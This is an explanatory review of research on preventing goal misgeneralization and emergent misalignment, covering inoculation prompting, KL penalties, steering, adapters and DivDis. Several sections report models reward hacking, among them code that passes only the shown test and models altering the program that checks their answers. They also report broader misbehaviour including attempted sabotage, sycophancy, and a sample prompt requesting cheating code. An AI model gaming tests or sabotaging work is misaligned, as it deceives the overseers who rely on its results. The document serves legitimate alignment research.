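Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from recorded actions and rewards, without any new trials. The developer can still choose which recordings the learner sees most often. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta et al., 2023) tested active sampling, which selects the recordings that seem most informative given the current model. On datasets designed to be ambiguous, active sampling reduced causal confusion with much less training than random sampling. However, it can only select situations that are in the recordings.

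Causal confusion also affects rewards learned from preferences. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien et al., 2023) found that a learned reward could predict preferences accurately on test data and still produce a bad policy. Irrelevant inputs, errors in the stated preferences and missing information about the situation made this worse. High accuracy on test data is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned what people want, because an agent trained on it will seek out situations that the recorded comparisons may not include.

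Robots that learn from large collections of demonstrations face a problem similar to Tülu 3's. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) connects their reliance on irrelevant features to low diversity and fragmentation in the training data. If one laboratory records only cup-lifting and another only drawer-opening, the robot can infer the task from the background alone. Collecting both tasks in both laboratories would remove this correlation. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) instead models the causal structure of the policy. *PerturBot* (2026) uses perturbations during training to weaken shortcuts in models that turn images and spoken or written instructions into movements.

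## Stating the goal or the unwanted behavior in the training input

A developer can change which examples a system learns from by reweighting them or editing recordings. A developer can also change the input that comes with each example. In goal-conditioned training, for example, the agent receives the goal as an extra input and trains on many different goals.

### Training on many goals

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul et al., 2015) introduced a widely used form of this idea. An ordinary value function $V(s)$ predicts the future return from a state $s$ for one fixed goal. A universal value function $V(s,g)$ also takes the goal $g$ as input, so a single network can learn about many goals and make predictions for new ones. The policy changes in the same way, from $\pi(a \mid s)$ to $\pi(a \mid s,g)$, where $a$ is the action. Training then raises the average return over goals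 as well as levels:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[V_g(\pi(\cdot \mid \cdot, g);\, m)\big]$$

Here $V_g$ is the return in level $m$ when the reward is for reaching $g$.

Suppose every CoinRun level contains a coin, a gem and a key, with one of them at the right end, and the instruction names each of the three equally often. An agent that always runs to the right would reach the named object in only a third of the levels. No single destination works for every instruction, so the agent has to use the instruction to earn full reward.

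The goal can be an image or a sentence. *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning* (2020) used recordings of people operating a robot without any assigned task as training examples. An image of what the robot had achieved served as the goal, and a small part of the recordings also received written instructions. One policy learned from both images and instructions, but received only instructions at test time. When a pretrained language model processed the instructions, the policy could handle many synonyms that were missing from its training data.

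Sentences are easier for people to provide than images, but they may work less well. *Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023) notes that robots trained to imitate people from written instructions need a label for every recording and generalize poorly to new scenes. Robots trained on other kinds of goal input handle objects much better.

*Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, a 2023 master's thesis by Giulio Starace, applied language instructions directly to goal misgeneralization. Its tests used BabyAI, a simulated grid world, with instructions such as "go to the key". Instructions should be less ambiguous than a reward alone, because many different tasks can produce the same reward number, while a sentence can specify which task is meant. However, the agent still has to learn to use the sentence.

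### When the agent ignores or misreads the instruction

An agent can ignore its instruction if the situation always gives the same information. For example, if every level contains a coin and a gem, but in training all desert levels come with "get the coin" and all snow levels with "get the gem", the agent can choose the correct object from the terrain alone.

| Level and instruction | Agent that follows the instruction | Agent that follows the background |
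|---|---|---|
| Desert, "get the coin" (training) | Coin | Coin |
| Snow, "get the gem" (training) | Gem | Gem |
| Desert, "get the gem" (new) | Gem | Coin |
| Snow, "get the coin" (new) | Coin | Gem |

Both agents earn full reward in training. The remedy is to pair each level with several instructions that require different actions, so that an agent can't infer its task from the level alone. The same remedy applies to the robots that could infer their task from the laboratory.

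The agent can also use the instruction but learn the wrong meaning for it. If the coin is always at the right end, the agent could learn that "get the coin" means "go to the right end". Adding levels with the instruction "go to the right end" would not help, because both instructions would require the same moves. Training the agent to fetch gems and keys from random places probably would help, since it could then learn that the instruction names an object to find. A pretrained model that already knows the word "coin" also has an advantage, though fine-tuning can still teach it to go right when told to get the coin. Goal-conditioned training therefore reduces but does not remove the need for situations where the intended goal and the wrong one require different moves.

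Developers also cannot put every possible goal into words. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) trained agents in a simple environment where the input could specify only some of the possible goals. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no apparent reason. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment acted as a hidden instruction.

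### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Sometimes the training data consistently show behavior the developer does not want, and correcting the data is impractical. Inoculation prompting instead changes the training instructions to ask for that behavior, then leaves the request out after training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the same time, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

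One of the problems Wichers and colleagues studied is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is measured. Their training data consisted of programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt by returning the expected answer for that test, whatever the input. The method works as follows:

1. Identify the unwanted behavior in the training responses.
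2. Write several requests for it, and measure how often each one produces the behavior in the model before fine-tuning.
3. Add the most effective request to the training prompts, and leave the responses unchanged.
4. Fine-tune the model as usual.
5. Remove the request when the model is used. The developer can also replace it with a request for the opposite behavior.

Here is a simplified example:

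| Stage | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Training | Write a function that finds the largest number in a list. It should work only for the test below and fail on other lists. Test: for 3, 9 and 4, the answer is 9. |
| Deployment | Write a function that finds the largest number in a list. Test: for 3, 9 and 4, the answer is 9. |

The training response is a function that always returns 9. The user asked for this in the first prompt. The developer hopes the model will respond to the second prompt with a function that compares the numbers.

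### Why the request may prevent learning

Tan and colleagues propose that requesting the unwanted behavior in the training input makes the training responses less surprising. If the model already tends to cheat when asked, training on those responses should do little to change how it behaves when nobody asks.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this mathematically. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ in the training data, and $\pi_0$ the model before fine-tuning. Learning from the data is equivalent to training on a reward. Apart from a term that makes no difference to the result, this reward is

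$$r = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, C)}$$

where $C$ is the context, with or without the request, and $\beta$ is a constant. Suppose all training responses cheat, and the model cheats 2 percent of the time normally and 90 percent of the time when asked. With $\beta = 1$, the reward for cheating is $\log(1/0.02)$, or about 3.9, without the request. With the request, it is $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.1. The request does not make correct Python syntax much more likely, so the model can still learn that from the same responses.

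Wichers and colleagues have a rougher model that predicts the size of the effect:

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{asked}})$$

The left side is how much fine-tuning changes a trait under ordinary prompts. $T_{\text{data}}$ is the level of the trait in the training responses, and $T_{\text{asked}}$ is the level the original model shows when given the request. The factor $k$ is how well learning carries over from prompts with the request to prompts without it. In the example, with $k = 1$, fine-tuning raises cheating by 10 percentage points if the training prompts include the request and by 98 if they don't. In small experiments on GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was consistently close to 1.

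If this explanation is right, the meaning of the request should matter, and it does. Instructions unrelated to the unwanted behavior, such as one to answer in English, worked much worse in Wichers and colleagues' experiments. Tan and colleagues gave a sentence a new meaning by training a model to speak Spanish when its prompt said "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned the model on Spanish responses in capital letters, with that sentence as the inoculation prompt. The sentence worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

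### Results in supervised fine-tuning

Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of data. The last column gives the correlation between how strongly a request produced the behavior before training and how well that request prevented the model from learning the behavior.

| Training data | Unwanted lesson | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass only the test shown | Cheat on tests | Mixtral | 0.57 |
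| Restaurant reviews with high ratings only if they mention ambiance | Rate by ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| Math questions where the user's answer is always right | Agree with the user | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Persuasive but abusive Reddit replies | Be abusive | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |

The restaurant and math data are closest to goal misgeneralization, because a model can learn the wrong lesson from them even when every response is correct. In the restaurant data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. The researchers reversed this correlation for the test. The best request stated the correlation in the training prompt and recovered most of the accuracy the model otherwise lost. In the math data, agreeing with the user was always correct. Most requests that told the model the user was right made it less likely to accept wrong answers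 later.

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a second model, Qwen 2 7B, only on programs that cheated. With two of the four requests, the model solved more programming problems correctly than before fine-tuning, probably because it learned to follow instructions and write valid code without learning to cheat by default.

Small changes in the wording of an instruction can greatly change its effect. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training input reduced agreement with wrong answers, but the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" was much less effective. Requests to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement.

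Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included a request for Spanish, the model later answered in English and often used capitals. When they included a request for capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time, but adding a request for Spanish to the prompts for the Spanish half made it reliably answer in French.

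They also tested emergent misalignment on datasets of insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training input greatly reduced broad misbehavior after training on each dataset. But the models still showed the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code, when prompted without the sentence. A sentence that describes one unwanted trait should not be expected to prevent another.

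### Keeping some examples without the request

If every example includes the request, the model never sees how to behave without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) address this in *Don't Inoculate Everything* with stratified inoculation prompting. They take the 5 percent of examples that show the wanted behavior without the unwanted one and repeat them until they make up 25 percent of training. These examples have varied prompts that do not request the unwanted behavior, while the other examples keep the request.

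Across six combinations of models and traits, this reduced the unwanted behavior and preserved more of the wanted behavior than ordinary inoculation prompting. Repeating the same clean examples with the request attached helped less. Mistakenly treating bad examples as clean substantially increased the unwanted behavior, while mistakenly adding the request to clean examples had little effect, so it is safer to leave the request on doubtful examples.

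*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested the stratified method on programs that cheat, using a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model cheated on 96.3 percent of new problems. With the stratified method, it cheated on 4.9 percent and wrote correct code for 65.4 percent. But with the request back in the prompt, it cheated 75.6 percent of the time. The model had still learned to cheat, and any user could type the request.

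Africa and Holmes therefore replace the English request with an invented token. They first train the token's internal representation on about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers, without changing the rest of the model. They then use the token as the request during fine-tuning and delete it before deployment. In a test with reckless advice about extreme sports, English requests produced misaligned answers 32 percent of the time after stratified inoculation and 0.1 percent of the time after training with the token. The token did not work for agreement with wrong answers or for harassment. (*Inoculation Adapters*, below, replaces the request with a small set of added parameters, a method that belongs with changes to fine-tuning.)

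### Reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning uses fixed responses, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own, so a request for bad behavior also changes which responses it generates.

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). A model learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's real training environments and then misbehaved more broadly, including by attempting sabotage. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this broader misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, though the model still learned to cheat. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

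Evidence that inoculation prevents the cheating itself is weaker. Africa and Holmes cite a benchmark by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation prompting only partly protected against reward hacking.

Reinforcement learning can also amplify cheating that a model picked up in fine-tuning, so even a few bad examples that the developer overlooks can matter. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on an arithmetic puzzle in which a model could either find the answer or cheat by altering the program that checked it. One model with 7 billion parameters did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. But when the researchers first fine-tuned it on 15,599 worked solutions, about 1.2 percent of which cheated, it cheated on more than 96 percent of puzzles after reinforcement learning.

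A request for bad behavior can make the model discover that behavior sooner, and the reward then reinforces it. Africa and Holmes describe recontextualization as a way around this. The model writes its responses under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, and the developer then trains it on those responses as if the prompt had permitted misbehavior. The request then affects what the model learns from its responses without affecting which behaviors it tries.

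### Teaching the meaning of an invented word in midtraining

An invented word means nothing to a model at first, so it cannot explain the training responses. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a 120-billion-parameter model the meaning of such a word during midtraining. They added a new token for a "quarantine" mode, then trained the model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents in which AIs behave badly in this mode and behave well outside it, along with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text.

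The researchers next trained the model to chat, then fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing risky financial, medical and sports advice. The fine-tuning prompts said the model was in quarantine mode. In tests without the token, inoculation midtraining reduced risky advice by an average of 31.5 percentage points and broader misalignment by 20.25 points, compared with a model trained without the documents or the special prompts. The model still learned harmless features of the training responses, such as writing in German.

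Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more than midtraining did, had a similar effect on broader misalignment, and generally preserved the harmless features at least as well. The midtraining results also depended heavily on the setup. Midtraining did not work consistently on a model with 30 billion parameters, and on one with 550 billion it reduced broader misalignment but not risky advice. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and higher with 1.8 billion, so adding documents did not always help.

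Documents that associated the token with harmless habits, such as relating every question to baking, also reduced misalignment, though usually by less. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training in any special context, rather than from what the context means.

When reinforcement learning rewarded only risky advice, midtraining on the documents covering the widest range of bad behavior worked in every run, while ordinary inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But when the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, ordinary inoculation prompting did better. The midtrained model had partly learned to associate risky advice with the formatting instructions.

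### Limits

The developer has to know about the unwanted behavior and be able to get the model to show it by asking. Qwen 2 7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions before the experiment, never cheated when Wichers and colleagues asked it to, so they could not use this test to choose among their requests. A model with safety training may refuse such requests. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts often failed to produce bad advice, perhaps for this reason. Asking the model to play a villainous advisor produced more misalignment.

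Inoculation can also suppress traits the developer wants. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both empathetic and playful, and asked for playfulness in the training prompts. This kept the model from learning playfulness, as intended, but also from learning empathy. Playful responses tend to be empathetic too, so in their equation the request raised $T_{\text{asked}}$ for both traits and left little for training to add. A developer can check for this before training by measuring how a request affects the wanted traits.

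The unwanted behavior can also return under prompts that only resemble the request. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that even some harmless-looking prompts bring it back.

A more basic limitation is that inoculation can keep training from replacing a good default behavior with a bad one, but the starting model must already have the good default. The restaurant experiment succeeded because Llama 3 could already judge whether a review was positive. If an agent like the one in CoinRun were trained with the input "go to the right end" and the developer later removed it, the agent might stop running right by default, but nothing in its training would have taught it to look for the coin instead.

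## Fine-tuning without spreading unwanted behavior

Inoculation prompting changes only the training input. Developers can also change the fine-tuning procedure, either to preserve a pretrained model's good behavior while it learns a new task or to teach a model a wanted trait from examples that also show an unwanted one. Preserving good behavior mostly means limiting how much the model changes. To teach only the wanted trait, the developer has to limit some changes and allow others.

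### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a network's last layer (the head) and leaves the features below it unchanged. Across ten image datasets with distribution shifts, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on familiar data (85 percent on average, against 83) but less accurate on shifted data (59 percent against 66).

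They explain this with a small linear network that predicts $v^\top B x$, where $B$ computes the features and $v$ is the head. Each step of fine-tuning changes the features in proportion to

$$v\,(Y - XB^\top v)^\top X$$

where $X$ contains the training inputs and $Y$ the right answers. This expression is zero in any direction that no training input has. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features for familiar inputs but not for unfamiliar ones, and then fits the head to the changed features.

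Suppose the right answer is always $x_1 + x_2$, pretraining has produced this feature, and the head starts at 0. In every training example, $x_2$ is 0. Linear probing raises the head to 1, which gives the right answer for all inputs. Full fine-tuning in small steps changes both the head and the feature, ending with a head of 0.786 and the feature $1.272\,x_1 + x_2$. The network is right on the training data, because $0.786 \times 1.272 = 1$, but its answer is more than 20 percent too low when only $x_2$ is nonzero.

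Kumar and colleagues tested a remedy called LP-FT, which does linear probing first and full fine-tuning afterwards. In the example, the head is already 1 when full fine-tuning starts, so there is no error left to distort the features. In their experiments, LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by 10 percentage points on shifted data and 1 point on familiar data. However, it depends on good pretrained features. When the features were poor or the shift was small, full fine-tuning could do better than linear probing even on shifted data. LP-FT also doesn't control which of the good features the model uses. If the coin is always by the wall, a new head can rely on either, which is why last-layer retraining uses balanced data.

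Another early method averages parameters. WiSE-FT, from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), fine-tunes a model as usual and then mixes its parameters $\theta_1$ with the original ones $\theta_0$:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The original model did better under distribution shift, the fine-tuned model did better on familiar data, and accuracy stayed high for mixtures of the two. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) similarly mixes an early and a late stage of fine-tuning to combine the early model's varied answers with the late model's accuracy. Reinforcement learning reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the mixture than when it started from either stage alone. But averaging scales back every parameter change by the same factor, whether the change was wanted or not.

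### Penalizing changes in behavior

A KL penalty limits changes in a model's outputs rather than its parameters. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The developer adds the divergence between the current model $\pi_\theta$ and the original model $\pi_0$ to the ordinary training loss, with a constant $\lambda$ that sets its strength:

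$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The penalty's effect depends heavily on which prompts it covers. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuning data, where it opposes the changes the developer is training for. They compared it with mixing ordinary helpful conversations into the training data. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on either bad medical advice or algebra puzzles that swap the meanings of symbols such as + and ×.

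| Change to fine-tuning | Broad misalignment (%) | Bad medical advice (%) | Swapped-symbol puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| 5% ordinary examples, chosen at random | 4.4 | 52.0 | 28.5 |
| 5% ordinary examples, chosen by score | 1.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 |

The KL penalty prevented the model from learning the puzzles at all. It did not interfere with learning to answer questions in Faroese, a task that was new but did not contradict anything the model had already learned. Accuracy on that task was 44.6 percent with the penalty and 41.6 percent without it. The penalty may therefore do the most harm when a task goes against a strong habit.

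Kaczér and colleagues chose examples by score. They first fine-tuned several models to be misaligned, using harmful data from other subjects, then selected ordinary answers to which these models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. They also removed refusals, because training on them tended to make the model incoherent. Using the selected examples reduced broad misalignment by 94.3 percent on average over four harmful datasets, and the model still learned the narrow task. Each result comes from a single run.

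*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) ranked the methods differently. When models were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, a KL penalty worked better than mixing in other data, and adding alignment data to the mix was not enough by itself. The penalty covered neutral prompts unrelated to the task, so it did not directly oppose learning the task. This difference, along with how each team chose its extra data, may explain the disagreement.

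### Why on-policy reinforcement learning forgets less

Some training methods keep a model close to the original without a penalty for moving away from it. One is on-policy reinforcement learning, which trains a model on answers it has just written. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3 billion parameter language model on math, science questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning left performance on unrelated tasks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task but reduced performance on unrelated tasks much more.

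Their explanation starts from the fact that a task usually has many correct solutions. When rewards are simply right or wrong, they prove that, under certain conditions, on-policy learning converges to the fully successful policy closest to the original:

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^*} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $P^*$ is the set of policies that always earn the reward. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30 percent of the time, by method B 10 percent of the time, and otherwise fails. The closest policy in $P^*$ uses A 75 percent of the time and B 25 percent, and its KL divergence from the original model is $\log(1/0.4)$, or 0.92. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions that all use B would increase the divergence to $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30.

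To test whether this distance matters, Shenfeld and colleagues trained small networks to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, counting any digit of the same parity as a correct answer. KL divergence on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the parameters or internal activations had changed explained 34 to 58 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

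*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the measures of forgetting included two safety tests. In one comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised performance on an arithmetic task by 25.5 percentage points and lowered performance elsewhere by 36.4. Reinforcement learning raised performance on the task by 60.4 points with no loss elsewhere. Removing the usual KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases. Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data explains the reduced forgetting, but found that KL divergence does not always predict forgetting.

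They also found an alternative that takes less compute. Supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting if the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers written only once, by the original model, did not have this benefit.

Staying close to the original model is good only if the original model behaves well. If method A in the example pursues a proxy goal and method B the intended one, the model remains more likely to pursue the proxy after on-policy learning.

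### Learning one trait and not the other

Suppose a company wants a model to answer in French, but its French training examples all contain reckless advice. Limiting how much training changes the model would also limit how well it learns French. Three methods are designed to block only the recklessness. Like inoculation prompting, all three add an intervention during training and remove it before anyone uses the model.

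**Concept ablation fine-tuning** removes the unwanted concept from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token. *Inoculation Adapters*, by Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), describes the method, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. Record the model's activations on the same text before and after ordinary fine-tuning, and find the main directions in which they differ.
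2. For each direction, read the texts that activate it most, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept. A person or another model can do this.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, and remove those directions from its activations at every step: $h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$, where the columns of $Q$ are the selected directions.
4. Stop removing them when training ends.

If the activations are $(3, 4)$ and the unwanted concept is the first coordinate, the rest of the network receives $(0, 4)$. Training then cannot use the concept to fit the examples.

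**Preventative steering** adds the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. The developer first asks the model the same questions under a prompt that encourages the trait and one that discourages it, and keeps the answers that follow their prompt. The developer then subtracts the average activations for the discouraged set from those for the encouraged set to get a persona vector $e$, and adds a multiple of it to the activations at one layer as the model trains, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha e$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data.

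**An inoculation adapter** also supplies the unwanted trait, but through added parameters. It is a LoRA, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to one of the model's large ones. The developer trains this adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait, then freezes it. A second adapter then learns from the mixed examples while the frozen one is attached:

$$y = Wx + B_{\text{bad}}A_{\text{bad}}\,x + B_{\text{task}}A_{\text{task}}\,x$$

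Only the task adapter remains after training. Since the frozen adapter already produces reckless advice, the task adapter should mostly learn French. In most of the experiments, attaching the frozen adapter lowered the loss at the start of training, as this explanation predicts.

### How removing or adding a trait can go wrong

Blocking an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can also stop the model from learning the task. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed four directions per layer associated with a reckless character while fine-tuning a 14 billion parameter model on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But a score for the narrow behavior in the training data also fell, from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf derived both measures from the same ratings, so the experiment cannot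 show whether the method stopped the behavior from spreading or stopped the model from learning it at all.

The direction of steering also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the bad persona during fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from 24 to 51 percent, apparently because training compensated for the steering.

In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, preventative steering toward the bad persona reduced broad misalignment by an average of 96.6 percent, more than any other method. It failed in reinforcement learning, probably because the steered model also writes the answers it learns from. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on math problems from 66 to 91 percent, but with strong steering, it fell to 38 percent.

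Steering can also change behavior that nobody was measuring. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers containing made-up facts and steered them toward making up facts. In one model, the trait was still at 77 percent under the strongest steering, but the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3 to 4.4 percent. When they steered another model toward sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), that success rate rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. General knowledge scores barely changed, so a developer checking only those would have missed both effects. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once.

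### Nine tests of selective learning

Many experiments on emergent misalignment count a method as successful if the model still gives bad medical advice but does not misbehave elsewhere. Riché and colleagues point out that this criterion favors methods that block all generalization, because the only behavior a method has to preserve is the narrow one in the training data. In practice, developers usually want what the model learns to generalize beyond that data, so that a model trained to give sports advice in French also answers cooking questions in French.

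Their own tests therefore use a wanted and an unwanted trait that both generalize. They cover five model families, and the last three use unwanted traits that a prompt cannot reliably produce:

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Academic references | Misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Misalignment from financial advice |
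| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3 32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B, without instruction training | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

They score each trait on a scale where 0 is its level in the original model. A score of 1 is the wanted trait's level after training on clean examples, or the unwanted trait's level after ordinary training on mixed examples. To choose between versions of a method, they subtract the unwanted score from the wanted one. A method that blocks both traits almost entirely might score 0.1 on each, for a difference of 0, the same as ordinary fine-tuning that fully learns both. A method that scores 0.8 on the wanted trait and 0.2 on the unwanted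 one gets 0.6, although its unwanted score is twice as high as the first method's.

For the French and extreme-sports test, the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 5,000 pieces of dangerous sports advice into French. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 unrelated conversations, which another model had rewritten to be badly misaligned. After fine-tuning, they asked the models 48 general questions ten times each. The model trained with the adapter was less misaligned than one trained with inoculation prompting, and about as likely to answer in French.

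The cipher test checks whether the method can block a new ability. The cipher moves the first letter of each word 7 places along the alphabet, the second 8 places, and so on, so "oui" becomes "vcr". The training data contained 50,000 answers in encoded French and no unencoded French. Ordinary fine-tuning began to teach the model the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not prevent this, because the original model could not write in the cipher when asked. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher.

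Riché and colleagues also tested two variants with gates, which learn how strongly to apply the frozen adapter to each token. In the complementary version, the task adapter is weaker wherever the frozen adapter is stronger. Averaged over the nine tests, the methods compared as follows:

- The plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most, but retained less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering.
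- The gated adapter retained about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering, with stronger suppression.
- The complementary version retained about as much as ordinary fine-tuning, and suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as preventative steering.
- Concept ablation and the KL penalty did worse overall, and the KL penalty did worst of all, even at the best of three strengths for each test.

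The KL penalty covered neutral conversations, where it discouraged the model from using French as much as from being reckless. This is why the penalty can look effective on bad medical advice but weak here.

The confidence intervals are wide and the results vary a lot between tests, so it is unclear how much better the adapters are than the best alternatives. The comparison was somewhat unfavorable to the adapters, because the researchers trained only one adapter of each kind but used the best of three versions each for inoculation prompting and preventative steering in the four misalignment tests. However, their version of concept ablation took its directions from the inoculation adapter, so the original method may not perform as poorly.

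Control experiments suggest that the adapter's content matters. A random adapter of the same size had about the same result as ordinary fine-tuning, and an adapter trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait much less.

Inoculation prompting can create hidden triggers, such as a prompt saying that the assistant is not evil. In three tests, the researchers found no new triggers with the plain adapter, a few weak ones with the gated adapter and several clear ones with the complementary version.

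### Choosing a method

A developer with only neutral data, such as ordinary conversations, can mix it into training or apply a KL penalty to the model's outputs on it. Both methods suit tasks meant to stay narrow. If a program can check the answers, on-policy reinforcement learning or repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers preserves existing skills better and needs no extra data.

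Preventative steering is easier to set up than concept ablation if the model's activations are accessible, prompts can produce the unwanted trait, and training does not use reinforcement learning. Concept ablation also requires someone to recognize which directions represent the trait. For traits that are hard to produce by prompting, preventative steering worked in only two of the three tests.

Training an inoculation adapter requires examples of the unwanted trait without the wanted one. These examples can come from a different subject, since adapters trained on unrelated conversations worked about as well as those trained on matching ones. The plain version is better if the unwanted trait is dangerous, and a gated version is better if losing the wanted trait would be a serious problem.

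None of the nine tests involved a proxy goal, and an inoculation adapter might not work against one. French and recklessness are separate parts of the same answer, so a frozen adapter can supply one while the task adapter learns the other. In CoinRun, an agent with a frozen adapter that already makes it run right would get nearly all the reward, so the task adapter would receive little training signal about the coin.

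## Training several hypotheses about the goal and choosing between them

Reweighting data and searching for high-regret levels both require the right answer, or a correct reward, in at least a few distinguishing situations. Sometimes the developer has no such answers or rewards. If every waterbird in the labeled photographs is on water, the photographs don't show whether the labels refer to the bird or the background. But the developer may have unlabeled examples of new situations, such as unsorted photographs of birds, or game levels with the coin moved and no reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as underspecified in distinguishing levels.

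One way to prevent goal misgeneralization is to train several hypotheses about the goal that all fit the labeled data but give different answers on the unlabeled data. A little extra information can then show which one is right.

### How DivDis works

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method of this kind called DivDis. Their example is a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand, which could learn to sort the images by animal or by background. DivDis works as follows:

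1. Build a network whose layers are shared except for the last, which has several versions called heads. Most of the experiments used two.
2. Train every head to give the right answers on the labeled images. At the same time, train the heads to give unrelated answers on unlabeled images, some of which show cows on sand or camels on grass.
3. Rank the unlabeled images by how far apart the heads' predictions are, adding up $|f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$ over all pairs of heads.
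4. Have a person label the images at the top of the ranking, usually 16 of them.
5. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

The full training loss is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i) \,\|\, p(y)\big)$$

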